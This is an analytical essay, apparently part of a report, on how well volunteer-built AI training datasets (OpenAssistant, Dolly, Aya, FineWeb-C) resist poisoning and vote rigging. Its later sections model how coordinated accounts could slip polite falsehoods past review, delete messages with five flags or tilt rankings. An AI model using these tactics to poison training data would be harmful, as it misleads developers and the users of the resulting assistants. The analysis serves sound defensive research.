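Reviewers had to divide their time between volunteers' original pairs and older material. The organisers had loaded about a million machine-translated pairs into the editing task, along with pairs from other existing datasets. Of the 65,270 edits that Aya released, 43,641 were of original pairs and 21,629 were of older material. Even if no pair was edited twice, fewer than a third of the 138,844 original pairs have an edited version in the dataset. Others may have received a thumbs-up without needing an edit, but Singh and colleagues don't report how many pairs nobody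 reviewed.

### How the Aya Score worked

Aya initially ranked volunteers by points, which rewarded quantity. Halfway through the project, the organisers introduced the Aya Score to make quality count as well. The score for one contributor was

Score = max(0, *Q* − 3) × *E* + (*T*₊ ÷ *T*) × *C*.

*E* is the number of pairs the person edited, and *Q* is the average rating reviewers gave those edits. *C* is the number of original pairs the person wrote. Of those, *T* received feedback and *T*₊ received positive feedback.

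Suppose a volunteer writes 100 original pairs. Others give feedback on 40 of them and approve 30, so the pairs contribute 0.75 × 100 = 75. The same volunteer makes 50 edits with an average rating of 3.8, which contribute 0.8 × 50 = 40, for a total of 115. If the average rating had been 3 or lower, the edits would have contributed nothing.

Friends could have raised this score easily. If they had rated all 50 edits at 5, the edits would have contributed 100 instead of 40. The approval rate was even easier to manipulate, because it doesn't depend on how many pairs received feedback. If a friend had approved one pair and the other 99 had received no feedback, the rate would have been 1 ÷ 1 and all 100 pairs would have counted in full. The formula is undefined for someone whose pairs received no feedback, because it divides zero by zero.

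After the organisers introduced the score, volunteers contributed more and wrote longer answers. Singh and colleagues regard this as a success, and longer answers were one of their aims, but neither change shows that the answers became more accurate.

The score determined leaderboard places and had no documented effect on what Aya published. A Discord bot also listed the top ten contributors each day, and people who reached 500, 1,000 or 5,000 contributions received certificates and project clothing. Someone who cheated could therefore win recognition and perhaps clothing, but gained no power over other people's entries.

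### Language Ambassadors

Aya had no moderators with documented powers like those of OpenAssistant's moderators. Its 84 Language Ambassadors came closest to that role. They were volunteers with native fluency who recruited contributors, chose suitable source material and looked for problems in their language's data. Six Regional Leads, also volunteers, selected and supported them. Ambassadors led group working sessions, and newcomers could attend a weekly meeting where organisers showed examples of good and bad entries.

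An ambassador who knew most of the contributors in a small language could have noticed a stranger submitting hundreds of odd answers. This familiarity may have been a better defence than a formal rule. However, some languages had no ambassador, and Singh and colleagues do not say that ambassadors could delete entries or ban people.

Ambassadors could also influence what a language's data was about. The Telugu ambassador told a newspaper that the team had included as many poems as it could find in a traditional form called Sathakam, which chatbots handled badly. The team did this openly to fill a real gap, and it probably improved the dataset. But an organised political group could have used the same methods to add less welcome material, particularly if the ambassador sympathised with the group.

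### Aya's release rule

For its release, Aya kept all original pairs but only the edits that changed at least five characters. It then left out any language with fewer than 50 contributions.

To measure an edit, Singh and colleagues used the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. They calculated it separately for the prompt and the answer, and added the results:

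*d* = distance(old prompt, new prompt) + distance(old answer, new answer).

They released the edited pair if *d* was at least 5, to avoid publishing near-duplicates. The rule is sensible for that purpose, but it doesn't measure whether an edit made the answer better or worse.

The rule can also keep a false answer and drop its correction. Suppose the correct chlorine limit is 4 milligrams per litre and the original answer gives 40. If an honest volunteer only deletes the zero, the edit distance is 1, so Aya publishes the false original and omits the correction. If the volunteer also adds a sentence of explanation, Aya publishes both versions. Aya likewise omits a saboteur's edit that only adds a zero to a correct answer, but the saboteur can get the error published by also rewriting the rest of the sentence.

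A language needed at least 50 contributions to be included in the release, but one person could have made them all in a few evenings. The included languages ranged from Kurdish, with 79 contributions, to Malagasy, with 14,597.

Low ratings alone probably never kept an entry out of the release. The release rule doesn't mention them, and the paper's appendix describes using ratings only to calculate scores and to invite further edits. As indirect evidence, the project reports releasing all of the volunteers' original pairs, even though their average approval ratio was about 0.81, meaning roughly one vote in five was a thumbs-down.

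In the dataset card, Singh and colleagues say that the organisers checked samples from the dataset in a final quality assessment, but not how large the samples were or what happened to entries that failed. The organisers may have deleted some bad entries by hand, but checking samples can't have removed every entry with a low rating.

Developers can't apply a stricter rule themselves, because the published files contain no ratings. Each entry has a prompt, an answer, a language, a code for the contributor and a label marking it as an original or an edit. The files don't link an edit to the pair it replaced, so a developer who wanted to keep only the corrected versions would have to match the texts by similarity.

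Unreviewed entries could also have ended up in Aya's test data. The organisers drew 1,750 test examples at random from the original pairs in seven languages, and they don't mention requiring that anyone approve the examples first.

### Languages with only a few contributors

Singh and colleagues report a median of 15 contributors per language and a mean of about 25. English had 130, while 12 languages had five or fewer, including Zulu and Sindhi, which had one each.

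Even 15 contributors could provide only limited review because they were rarely active at the same time. The average contributor worked on the project for five days, so 15 would have provided 75 days of work over eight months, or about one person working every three days. The work came in bursts, since people were most active just after joining and some took part in group sessions. Someone who submitted entries after a burst might have waited a long time for a reviewer.

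Peer review can't work with one contributor. Aya's volunteers reviewed the work of others in the same language, so the only person writing in Sindhi had no one to review theirs. Either they reviewed it themselves or it went unreviewed. People usually overlook their own misunderstandings, and a saboteur would approve their own falsehoods. A Sindhi speaker who wrote nothing could in theory have rated the entries, but Singh and colleagues don't report this.

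A second contributor helps only if that person is independent and knows the subject. If the two disagree about the chlorine limit, nobody can settle it. If they are friends, or one person with two accounts, the ratings are worthless even though the site lists each entry as reviewed.

The organisers could have excluded languages with fewer than, say, three active contributors, but this would have removed some of the languages that Aya was meant to help. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that individual contributors had a disproportionate influence on some languages, and that the data may reflect their opinions and priorities. A developer can reduce the risk by counting the contributor codes in each language and, where there are very few codes, having an outside speaker read the entries.

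### Aya's assessment of malicious users

Singh and colleagues judged that the risk of malicious users having submitted unsafe data was relatively low, because of peer review and the high proportion of entries that people had verified. In eight months of collection, nobody reported hateful, toxic or offensive material, either in the older datasets that volunteers edited or in the new entries they reviewed.

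They also acknowledge weaknesses in this argument. The site had no button for reporting toxic, harmful or offensive text, and there was no guarantee that every entry had been audited. They add that poisoning has rarely been observed in practice, but that experiments have shown it is a concern for instruction tuning with very few examples.

The absence of reports is still useful evidence against widespread abuse. If one original pair in a thousand had been abusive, the dataset would have contained about 139 abusive pairs. Volunteers edited up to 43,641 different original pairs, so if abusive pairs were as likely to be edited as others, volunteers would have seen up to about 44 of them. Even without a button for reporting abuse, somebody would probably have complained in a feedback box or on the project's Discord server. Aya's volunteers had mostly joined to support their own languages, which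 may explain why the project attracted few trolls.

The same reasoning doesn't apply to ten abusive entries in a language that only one person could read, let alone to polite falsehoods, which nobody would have reported as offensive. Singh and colleagues mention that political advertisements or campaign messages might offend some volunteers and not others. If all the reviewers for a language shared the same politics, such messages might have gone unreported.

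Singh and colleagues say that people had verified a high proportion of entries, but this claim is harder to assess because they don't give the figure. They support their conclusion about obvious abuse reasonably well, but they offer little evidence about subtle errors or slant.

### The three projects compared

The table compares Dolly and Aya with OpenAssistant. "None documented" means the project's published accounts describe no such step, although its staff may have done some informal checks.

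| | OpenAssistant | Dolly | Aya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | An email address or Discord account | Employment at Databricks | A Discord or Google account, with self-declared languages |
| Obstacle to Sybil accounts | Little beyond opening another account | One work identity per person | Little beyond opening another account |
| Review | Three reviews per message, and rankings of competing replies | None documented, though colleagues could answer a question again | Votes on original pairs and ratings of edits, with no minimum number |
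| Release rule | An acceptance score of at least 0.6 and, for the main file, a finished conversation tree | None documented | All original pairs, edits of at least five characters, and languages with at least 50 contributions |
| Moderation | Volunteer moderators, user flags and the Trollboard | None documented | Language Ambassadors who looked for problems, but no toxicity flag |
| Contributor codes in the published data | Yes | No | Yes |

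## What abuse has actually been found in volunteer-built data?

The best-documented abuse in the three datasets is that some OpenAssistant volunteers submitted ChatGPT's answers as their own. OpenAssistant's users and moderators also removed spam and insults. Outsiders later found many errors in Dolly, most of which look like honest mistakes. The projects' own accounts describe no coordinated attack, but their checks were best at catching spam and offensive language, so they could have missed a careful group that avoided both.

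### What OpenAssistant removed

OpenAssistant's second release contains 208,584 messages in 70,642 conversation trees. The table shows how much of this material people or software removed, and how the removals could have happened without an attack.

| Outcome | Number | Innocent causes |
|---|---|---|
| Messages deleted or rejected | 19,296, or about 9% of messages | Wrong language tag, poor writing, factual error |
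| Messages deleted, included in the row above | 5,414 | The same, or a position beneath another deleted message |
| Trees halted by moderators | 3,089, or about 4% of trees | More than 25 users skipped a reply |
| Trees aborted as low grade | 1,708, or about 2% of trees | An opening prompt with no clear request |

None of these figures is a count of attacks. The organisers list wrong language tags as a frequent reason for deletion, so messages that a volunteer wrote in Spanish while the site was set to English could have ended up in the same file as a troll's messages.

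The first figure, 19,296, may even include messages that nobody had judged. Adding it to the release's 189,288 accepted messages gives exactly the total, so no messages are counted separately as awaiting review. Yet 4,319 trees were still in initial prompt review, and the software may have counted some of their prompts as rejected because no one had accepted them yet.

Some rejected messages also seem to have stayed in the file that most developers use. The organisers describe this file of finished trees as free of spam and deleted messages, but their statistics for it list 135,174 messages, of which 129,517 were accepted and 4,376 were deleted. If the statistics are right, a developer who uses the whole file trains on 5,657 messages that OpenAssistant had rejected. A developer who knows about the problem can easily filter these out, because each message has fields for its review result and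 deletion.

Individual messages show how hard it is to count abuse. Undi95's *oasst2 toxic* collects messages from OpenAssistant's second release that had been rated as toxic. One tells the assistant to go to hell and die because its answer was inadequate. Another, which is harmless, asks, "Can you make this more understandable for a stupid person like me?" Even the first message could be useful, since OpenAssistant's guidelines told volunteers to answer rude users politely, and a model learns from the reply.

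About 59% of the 270 volunteers who answered the organisers' survey agreed that the messages they rated or ranked were of high quality, and about 11% disagreed. These volunteers were keen enough to answer a survey, so they may have been more forgiving than others.

### Testing moderation with a toxicity classifier

Kilcher and colleagues used Detoxify, a free program from 2020 that scores text for toxicity and five related qualities, to test the moderation of the first release. They compared 3,422 deleted messages with 71,359 retained ones in English, Spanish, Russian, French and Italian. The deleted group included messages that failed review and messages that moderators removed.

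| Category | Average for deleted messages | Average for retained messages | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 4.625% | 0.988% | 4.7 |
| Obscenity | 1.965% | 0.574% | 3.4 |
| Threat | 0.411% | 0.102% | 4.0 |
| Insult | 2.085% | 0.715% | 2.9 |
| Attack on an identity | 0.651% | 0.121% | 5.4 |
| Sexually explicit content | 1.390% | 0.177% | 7.9 |

The deleted messages scored higher in every category, which Kilcher and colleagues take as evidence that moderation worked. It is good evidence that volunteers and moderators removed offensive messages more often than others. But the deleted messages still averaged only 4.6%, which could mean that about one in twenty-two was extremely toxic and the rest were harmless, or that all of them were very slightly toxic. Either way, people must have deleted most of them for other reasons, such as factual errors or poor grammar.

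The low average for retained messages is less reassuring than it looks, because there were 21 times as many of them. If each score is the probability that a message is toxic, the expected numbers of toxic messages are

deleted: 3,422 × 0.04625 ≈ 158

retained: 71,359 × 0.00988 ≈ 705.

On this reading, moderation caught fewer than one toxic message in five. The true share caught is probably higher, because tiny scores for thousands of harmless messages add up. Kilcher and colleagues could have settled the question by reading the retained messages with the highest scores, but they report only averages.

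The test also excluded trees that were unfinished at export, including most opening prompts in the first release, which were still waiting in the lottery. Opening prompts took less effort to write than answers and may have been where a passing troll was most likely to post.

Kilcher and colleagues also checked Detoxify against volunteers' labels for 115,153 messages. The labels for hate speech, sexual content and inappropriate messages each correlated with at least one Detoxify category. This is a loose form of agreement. The guidelines also defined an inappropriate prompt as one without a clear request, which has little to do with toxicity.

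Different classifiers can give quite different results for chatbot conversations. In *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of conversations with ChatGPT and four other chatbots, the share of conversations with toxic user messages ranged from 6.8% to 9.7%, depending on whether the researchers used Detoxify or OpenAI's moderation tool. LMSYS's *ToxicChat* (2023) reports that classifiers trained on older kinds of toxic text do poorly on requests to chatbots. On a measure that penalises both missed abuse and false alarms, one model scored 42.7 out of 100 after training on a combination of older datasets and 72.1 after training on chatbot conversations. Detoxify is older than ChatGPT, so it may have similar gaps.

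Even a perfect toxicity classifier would miss polite falsehoods and civil but one-sided accounts, because it measures offensiveness rather than accuracy or balance.

In one small test of slant, Kilcher and colleagues gave political questionnaires to a model trained on OpenAssistant's data and took the majority answer from several attempts at each question. They found its answers more balanced and varied than ChatGPT's, but call the results very preliminary. The test might have revealed a strong political slant throughout the dataset, but it would not have revealed a campaign about one company or one law.

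### Answers pasted from ChatGPT

OpenAssistant collected its data when ChatGPT was new and popular, and some volunteers used ChatGPT to write their answers. The organisers banned people they caught and deleted their contributions. They also searched for and removed messages containing phrases such as "as a large language model" or "knowledge cutoff after September 2021". Users could vote down generic answers, which helped to find pasted text that contained no such phrases.

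This is the clearest case of volunteers knowingly breaking a project's rules, though they may have done so mostly to earn points. Kilcher and colleagues don't say how many people they banned or how many messages they removed. They acknowledge that some pasted text probably remains and that some users may have automated their submissions.

The phrase search was easy to evade, since someone could delete the sentence in which ChatGPT referred to itself and submit the rest. The search may also have removed honest work. The guidelines told volunteers who answered medical or legal questions to warn that, as a language model, the assistant could be wrong, and a volunteer who followed them might have used nearly the same words as ChatGPT.

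The first release also contains 8,576 messages that the organisers labelled as machine-written. Developers who want only human text can filter those out, but the pasted messages have no such label.

Reviewers completed hundreds of thousands of reviews but did not keep out pasted answers, which broke a plainly stated rule. They may have had no way to recognise pasted text, or no reason to object to it if the answer was good. Pasted answers are not necessarily false, and probably few of the people who pasted them wanted to change how a model behaved.

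### What outsiders found in Dolly

Dolly's defects were found after its release, and several people have tried to fix them. In one revision, Databricks removed records whose response repeated the request. In the same revision, where a record's reference passage was identical to its response, Databricks deleted the passage and relabelled the record as an open question. In another revision, it removed footnote marks left over from Wikipedia.

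*databricks-dolly-15k-curated-multilingual* is a corrected version of Databricks' dataset by Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling software. Argilla used a program to find suspicious records, and people then fixed about 400 of them by hand. Some Databricks employees had misunderstood the "context" field, which was meant for reference text. They had apparently used it to show where their answer came from, even if the passage was shorter than its supposed summary or didn't contain the requested information. Others had asked a short question, such as who Thomas Jefferson was, attached a very long passage, and given an equally long response. A clearer field name might have prevented many of these errors.

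In *How to detect bad data in your instruction tuning dataset*, He, Garg and Mueller looked for false answers using software from their company, Cleanlab. The software uses a language model to estimate how trustworthy each response is. The table lists some low-scoring responses, with a possible innocent explanation for each.

| Request | Response in Dolly | Correct answer, according to He and colleagues | Possible explanation |
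|---|---|---|---|
| Who invented the aeroplane? | Santos-Dumont, who flew in 1906 | The Wright brothers, in 1903 | Many Brazilians credit Santos-Dumont |
| What is the capital of Brazil? | Rio de Janeiro | Brasília | Rio was the capital until 1960 |
| What is the largest city on the Mississippi? | Saint Louis | Memphis, according to the attached passage | The writer confused cities with metropolitan areas |
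| When does the world celebrate Hindi Diwas? | 10 January | 14 September | World Hindi Day is on 10 January |

The last response is arguably right, because the question asks about the worldwide day and India's own Hindi Diwas is the one in September. He and colleagues may have added an error while trying to correct one. The response about Santos-Dumont, which has the lowest score of the four, may reflect a national tradition rather than ignorance. Either an employee trying to sabotage Dolly or one in a hurry could have written any of these responses.

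He and his colleagues also found misspellings, requests missing their last few words, and text that their software flagged as toxic. The toxic examples include a rant against people who pour milk before cereal and a letter that begins "Dear Drooling Moron". Both look like jokes, which Dolly's creative writing category allowed.

Cleanlab used its scores to filter out more than a quarter of the original 15,000 records, leaving about 10,800 in *databricks-dolly-15k-cleaned*. That share isn't an error rate, because the company chose how strict to make the filter, sells the software behind it, and doesn't report that anyone checked the discarded records by hand. Another user started from Argilla's version to make *Dolly 15k Curated*, dropping many records with duplicate requests and leaving 14,687. Some of those duplicates may have come from employees who answered a colleague's question again,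 which Databricks had allowed.

None of these people report finding sabotage. Without contributor codes, they had little chance of telling ten careless employees from one dishonest one.

### FineWeb-C

FineWeb-C, a more recent volunteer project run by the AI company Hugging Face, also has no recorded abuse, but it too did little to look for it. Volunteers rated how educational web pages were and flagged those that were malformed or in the wrong language. According to Hugging Face's *FineWeb2-C*, anyone with an account on the company's website could take part, and 321 people contributed 34,571 labels in about two weeks. By the time of Hugging Face's *FineWeb-C* (2025), 465 people had contributed 58,185 labels in 122 languages.

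Neither the announcement of the results nor the description of the published dataset, *fineweb-c*, mentions spam, trolling or labels given in bad faith. Some languages have many pages flagged as "problematic", but the flag describes the page rather than the volunteer who labelled it, and often means that software had misidentified the page's language.

The organisers left it to users to calculate how much volunteers agreed about pages that several people had labelled. Agreement can't be calculated for 26 of the 90 language entries in the published list, which counts different scripts separately, because each had only one annotator. The most active volunteer supplied 4,614 labels, about 8% of the total, and was the only annotator for Bavarian, Palatine German and Middle High German. This person's work probably helped the project a great deal, but there are no other volunteers' labels in those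 three languages to check it against.

Dishonest labels could have affected far more text than the volunteers read. *Introducing scandi-fine-web-cleaner* announced a classifier trained on the project's labels that can filter more than 43 million Danish documents. The Danish labels cover about 1,000 pages. If volunteers had consistently marked down pages on one subject, the classifier might have removed many similar pages, and a developer would have seen only that the collection had become smaller. Danish had 18 annotators, who often labelled the same pages, so one person would have had less influence there than in Bavarian.

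### Organised crowds that targeted other systems

Crowds have deliberately given AI systems bad input, but in the known cases they chose systems whose users, unlike OpenAssistant's volunteers, didn't need other people to approve what they wrote. The best-known early case is Tay, Microsoft's 2016 Twitter chatbot. Users got it to post racist and otherwise offensive messages, and Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by some of them.

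In 2026 such groups became larger and more open about their aims. *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (Gray, 2026) describes r/poison, a Reddit forum that started in January and had 46,000 followers by August. Its members discuss how to mislead AI systems that collect text from the web. In one coordinated effort, people posted that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June 2026, and the search engine DuckDuckGo's AI summary repeated this for a time to people who asked whether the president was dead. Another 2026 campaign, Poison Fountain, directs false text at the programs AI companies use to collect web pages.

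OpenAssistant's reviewers would very likely have rejected the rabies posts. One post said that the vice president had bitten Trump and had died two days earlier, aged 205. The summary probably drew on recent posts directly rather than on a model trained on them, because training and releasing a new model takes much longer. The case is therefore weak evidence about whether a group could get falsehoods through review, or whether a model would learn them.

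It does show that many people are interested in poisoning AI systems and that some will coordinate to do it. The forum has more than three times as many followers as OpenAssistant had volunteers, though most may only read it. Companies may have similar aims. Robbie Fordyce, a media researcher at Monash University, told Gray that poisoning works much like the marketing brands use to try to influence AI answers. A brand's employees would have good reason to write sensible, polite text that a reviewer would accept.

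Data collection for all three datasets ended before r/poison existed. Their contributors joined when volunteer-built assistants were new and few people depended on them, so there was less to gain from an attack. A project that opened to the public now might attract more hostile volunteers than these three did.

### Would anyone have noticed a quiet attack?

The lack of reported attacks is reassuring only to the extent that someone would have noticed one. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a dataset suffered a loud attack, with hundreds of insults and obvious lies, and the same chance that it suffered a quiet one, with polite and plausible answers. Suppose also that the project would have detected and reported 90% of loud attacks but only 10% of quiet ones. If there is no report, Bayes' rule gives these chances that an attack happened anyway:

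loud attack: (0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1%

quiet attack: (0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9) ≈ 9%.

The developer can nearly rule out a loud attack but has learned almost nothing about a quiet one. The starting figures are invented, but this difference doesn't depend on their exact values.

The assumption about loud attacks seems reasonable for OpenAssistant, where users could flag any message and moderators had the Trollboard. Aya's organisers received no reports of offensive material, which also counts against a loud attack there. Dolly had no documented review, but its data was public and several outsiders searched it for errors, so they would probably have noticed hundreds of obvious lies.

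A group working quietly might have planted fifty polite, false answers about drinking water in OpenAssistant. Reviewers and rankers might have noticed a few, but would have had no particular reason to connect them.

An audit like the one by He and colleagues would have had a better chance of catching the false chlorine limit, because the correct limit is easy to look up and a language model that has read it many times would probably give a false one a low score. The method is weaker for obscure facts and for true facts chosen to mislead. It is also weaker in many smaller languages, because language models can't yet produce good labels in them, as *fineweb-c*'s organisers point out. Aya's single-contributor languages were therefore harder for both machines and people to audit.

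Finding a false answer would still not reveal whether a group was behind it. In OpenAssistant, an investigator could look up everything else the same account wrote, but the published files give only the number of reviews for each message and their average result, not who reviewed it. FineWeb-C does publish a code for the annotator behind each label. Finding out whether the same few OpenAssistant accounts kept approving each other's answers would require the project's original server records, and Kilcher and colleagues don't report having checked them for this.

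## How many accounts would a coordinated group need to control what is released?

The number depends on what the group wants to do. A group that carried out a tenth of all OpenAssistant reviews would have got fewer than 3% of its openly abusive messages released, but a single account could usually have got a polite falsehood through review. Five accounts could probably have deleted someone else's message, and one account could have written everything Aya released in some languages.

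### Two votes out of three

Suppose a site shows each message to three randomly chosen reviewers and releases it if at least two accept it. OpenAssistant's settings match this rule if its acceptance score was the share of reviewers who accepted a message, which is the simplest possibility but unconfirmed. Let *p* be the share of all reviews done by members of a coordinated group, who accept anything the group submits. Suppose the group answers the question about chlorine in tap water with an insult, which every honest reviewer rejects.

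The insult passes if two or three of its reviewers are members. The chance that all three are members is *p*³. The chance of exactly two members is 3*p*²(1 − *p*), because each member turns up with probability *p*, the honest reviewer turns up with probability 1 − *p*, and the honest reviewer can come first, second or third. The total is

P(pass) = 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

At *p* = 10% this is 0.03 − 0.002 = 0.028, so about one insult in 36 gets through.

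The formula also gives the chance that the group blocks a good message, since two of the three reviewers must be members for the group to reject it. It also gives the chance that the group reverses the order of two replies when all honest rankers agree on that order, because ranked pairs is then a majority vote among three people. The last two columns of the table show the results under a stricter rule, in which a single rejection keeps a message out.

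| Group's share of reviews | Group wins a two-of-three vote | Insult passes under the stricter rule | Good message fails under the stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03% | 0.0001% | 3.0% |
| 5% | 0.7% | 0.01% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 0.8% | 48.8% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 2.7% | 65.7% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 12.5% | 87.5% |

Under the two-of-three rule, doubling a group's small share of the reviews roughly quadruples its chance of success, because two members have to review the same message. Small groups therefore achieve very little. The stricter rule would keep out almost every insult, but a group with 10% of the reviews could then block more than a quarter of everyone else's messages.

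In OpenAssistant, a dishonest reviewer may have been able to reject a message alone by ticking both "spam" and "wrong language", but an honest reviewer who ticked only "spam" could not have done so.

### From reviews to accounts

Because *p* is a share of reviews, a few busy accounts can matter as much as many less active ones. Kilcher and colleagues report 461,292 quality ratings in the first release. If each rating was one review, a group would have had to add about 51,000 reviews to account for a tenth of the new total. That would have taken about 1,100 accounts at the project's average of 46 tasks per volunteer, or 51 accounts at 1,000 reviews each. Those 51 might not have stood out, because a few power users already did much of the work.

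With Sybil accounts, the group would not have needed to find recruits, but it would still have had to do the reviews. At one minute each, 51,000 reviews would take one person about 850 hours, or five months of full-time work, though software could have done them much faster.

The group would have had to write about 3,600 insults to get 100 into the dataset, and the 3,500 that didn't get in would have put their authors at the top of the Trollboard.

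### When honest reviewers miss the problem

The calculation changes completely if honest reviewers sometimes accept a bad message. Let *a* be the probability that they do. A randomly chosen reviewer then accepts the message with probability

*q* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*a*,

and the message passes with probability 3*q*² − 2*q*³.

The friendly answer gives a safe chlorine limit that is ten times too high. If an honest reviewer rejects it only 20% of the time, *q* is 0.8 with no accomplices, and the answer passes 89.6% of the time. The table compares this answer with cruder messages.

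| Chance that an honest reviewer rejects the message | Passes with no accomplices | Group does 5% of reviews | Group does 10% | Group does 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (an insult) | 0% | 0.7% | 2.8% | 10.4% |
| 90% (an obvious lie) | 2.8% | 5.7% | 9.5% | 19.1% |
| 50% (a doubtful claim) | 50.0% | 53.7% | 57.5% | 64.8% |
| 20% (a disguised falsehood) | 89.6% | 90.5% | 91.4% | 93.1% |

Accomplices occasionally get the insult released when it would otherwise fail, but they hardly change the disguised falsehood's chance of release. A group gains far more from better writing than from more accounts. If it rewrites an obvious lie so that half of honest reviewers accept it, the chance of release rises from 2.8% to 50%. With the original wording, the group would have to do 44% of all the reviewing to reach 50%.

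The 20% is an example. Any message that honest reviewers reject less than half the time will pass more often than not, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure.

The formula also assumes that honest reviewers make their mistakes independently. They may not, because a clumsy falsehood is easy for all of them to spot. If every reviewer caught the same one false answer in five and missed the other four, 80% would pass instead of 90%. Accomplices would then make no difference to those four, which would pass anyway, and would help the fifth pass only as much as they help an insult pass.

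Accomplices matter more when honest reviewers skip answers they can't judge, as OpenAssistant asked them to. Suppose the site offers an answer about an obscure chemical to 100 people, 10 of whom belong to the group. Of the 90 honest reviewers, 72 skip it and 18 recognise the error and reject it. The group then supplies 10 of the 28 verdicts, or 36%. If the site keeps offering the answer until it has three verdicts, the answer passes 29% of the time, compared with 2.8% if nobody had skipped. Skipping could have made a small group about ten times as effective on specialised subjects.

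Honest people also disagree when ranking two decent answers. If each honest ranker is equally likely to prefer either answer, a group with 10% of the rankings raises its favourite's chance of winning from 50% to 57.5%, and a group with 2% raises it to 51.5%. For pairs this close, the gain is roughly proportional to the group's share, so over thousands of pairs even a small group would tilt the merged rankings slightly towards its taste.

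### Reviewers who choose their messages

These figures assume that the site chooses who reviews each message. If group members can choose to review each other's messages, two reviewers are enough to get a message accepted, however many honest volunteers the project has, because acceptance requires only two of the three reviews. The author can't be one of the reviewers, so the group needs three accounts in total.

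The tables' low figures for small groups would not apply to OpenAssistant if it counted voluntary labels towards the three reviews, which is unconfirmed.

Even if a site assigns messages, members have some choice if they can decline tasks until a friend's message comes up. This takes longer in a busy language. If 1,000 messages are waiting and the site picks among them at random, a member will need about 1,000 offers on average to reach a particular one. If only 20 are waiting, it takes about 20. Other people may also finish reviewing the message first, which is more likely in the busy language.

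### Small languages

A group of five has a negligible effect among 500 equally active reviewers. Its share is 1%, and about one insult in 3,400 gets through. Among 20 equally active reviewers, the same group has a share of 25%, and about 16% of insults get through according to the formula, roughly 500 times the rate in the larger pool.

The formula slightly overstates the risk here because it allows the same person to review a message twice. If the three reviewers must be different people, there are 1,140 ways to choose them from 20. Of these, 150 include exactly two members and 10 include three, so the chance is 160 ÷ 1,140 = 14.0%. If the author is one of the five and can't review their own message, four members remain among 19 reviewers and the chance falls to 9.7%.

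If each of the five members did twice as many reviews as an honest volunteer, the group would do 40% of the reviews, and the share of its insults that passed would rise again, to 35% by the original formula.

This could have happened in many of OpenAssistant's languages. English, Spanish, Russian, French and Italian made up more than 83% of the first release. The other 30 languages shared at most about 27,000 messages, or about 900 each on average. A group that controlled one of these languages would have controlled less than 1% of the dataset, so the damage would have been smaller too. But for a developer building an assistant in that language, it might have been most of the relevant data.

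### Five flags

Red-flagging messages was an easier way for a group to suppress them than voting them down in review. OpenAssistant deleted a reply at its fifth red flag, or the whole conversation tree if the flags were on its opening prompt. If the labels that volunteers could put on any message counted as red flags, five accounts were enough to delete any message, whether the project had 100 volunteers or 13,500. To block half of its targets through ordinary reviews, the group would have needed to do half of all the reviewing.

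Flagging opening prompts would have done the most damage. Finished trees in the first release averaged 8.4 messages, so if the five members had each flagged the same 100 prompts, they could have removed about 840 messages, or 0.9% of the finished file. At half a minute per flag, this would have taken each member less than an hour. A group that submitted a tenth of all reviews would have needed about 30,000 attempts to get 840 insults past the reviewers.

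A group might also have halted a tree by having 26 accounts skip the task of replying to one of its messages. This would have taken more accounts than flagging, but the group would not have had to accuse anyone, so a moderator would have had less reason to investigate.

A moderator who checked the flags on several deleted prompts could have noticed the same five names each time and reversed the deletions, but someone would first have had to suspect that legitimate messages were being deleted.

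### Losing the whole account

OpenAssistant's moderators could delete everything an account had written, so each new bad message put the account's earlier ones at risk. Let *d* be the chance that a moderator catches a given bad message and deletes all of its author's work. If these chances are independent, an account that writes *n* bad messages survives with probability (1 − *d*)ⁿ. It leaves an average of *n*(1 − *d*)ⁿ bad messages in the dataset, assuming that reviewers accept them all.

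| Bad messages written | Account survives if *d* = 1% | Average number left | Account survives if *d* = 5% | Average number left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9.0 | 60% | 6.0 |
| 20 | 82% | 16 | 36% | 7.2 |
| 50 | 61% | 30 | 8% | 3.8 |
| 100 | 37% | 37 | 0.6% | 0.6 |
| 200 | 13% | 27 | Almost never | Almost none |

With a 5% risk per message, an account leaves about seven bad messages in the dataset at best, and writing more than 20 lowers that number. To keep 100 in the dataset, the group would need about 14 accounts, or three if the risk were 1%. This power therefore limits a saboteur who writes many messages from one account far more than it limits someone who can open new accounts with fresh email addresses.

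Moderators couldn't make *d* very high by removing people after a single rejected message, because they would also have removed many honest volunteers. OpenAssistant rejected or deleted about 9% of the messages in its second release, often for harmless reasons. In the first release, volunteers wrote about 11 messages each. At a 9% risk per message, an honest volunteer who wrote 11 would have had only a 35% chance of keeping their work. Moderators therefore had to judge whether the volunteer meant harm, which is harder when a message contains an incorrect figure than when it contains an insult.

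The risk of being caught also fell mainly on authors. The Trollboard ranked people by complaints about their own contributions, so members who only reviewed would rarely have appeared on it. If moderators removed whoever wrote a false answer, the accomplices who had approved it could still have approved false answers from someone else.

### One account in Aya

Aya apparently published original pairs regardless of their ratings, so a group needed only one account to publish an insult or a falsehood in any language with at least 50 contributions, and more accounts wouldn't have let it suppress other people's pairs by giving them low ratings.

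With more effort, the group could have supplied a larger share of the data in one language. Aya released about 3,140 pairs per language on average, so one person could have supplied a tenth of a typical language's data by adding about 350. At three minutes per pair, this would have taken about 17 hours. In Kurdish, which had 79 contributions, nine more would have been enough. A keen volunteer could easily have contributed this much, since one contributor submitted 3,684 entries in three languages.

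Adding OpenAssistant's three reviews to Aya would have helped only in languages with many contributors. The median language had 15. If five members of a coordinated group had joined, they would have made up a quarter of the 20 contributors, and about 16% of their insults would have passed review. Three reviews would have been impossible in Zulu and Sindhi, which had one contributor each.

### Vote rigging on Chatbot Arena

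Researchers have tested how many dishonest votes it takes to change a result on Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena. Visitors send a request, receive answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into a score for each model, such that

P(A beats B) = σ(score of A − score of B),

where σ is the same logistic function as in the training of reward models. It then publishes a ranking by score. A high place is good publicity, so companies have a motive to cheat. The votes resemble OpenAssistant's rankings, except that they help to rank whole models and a cheat must first work out which models wrote the answers.

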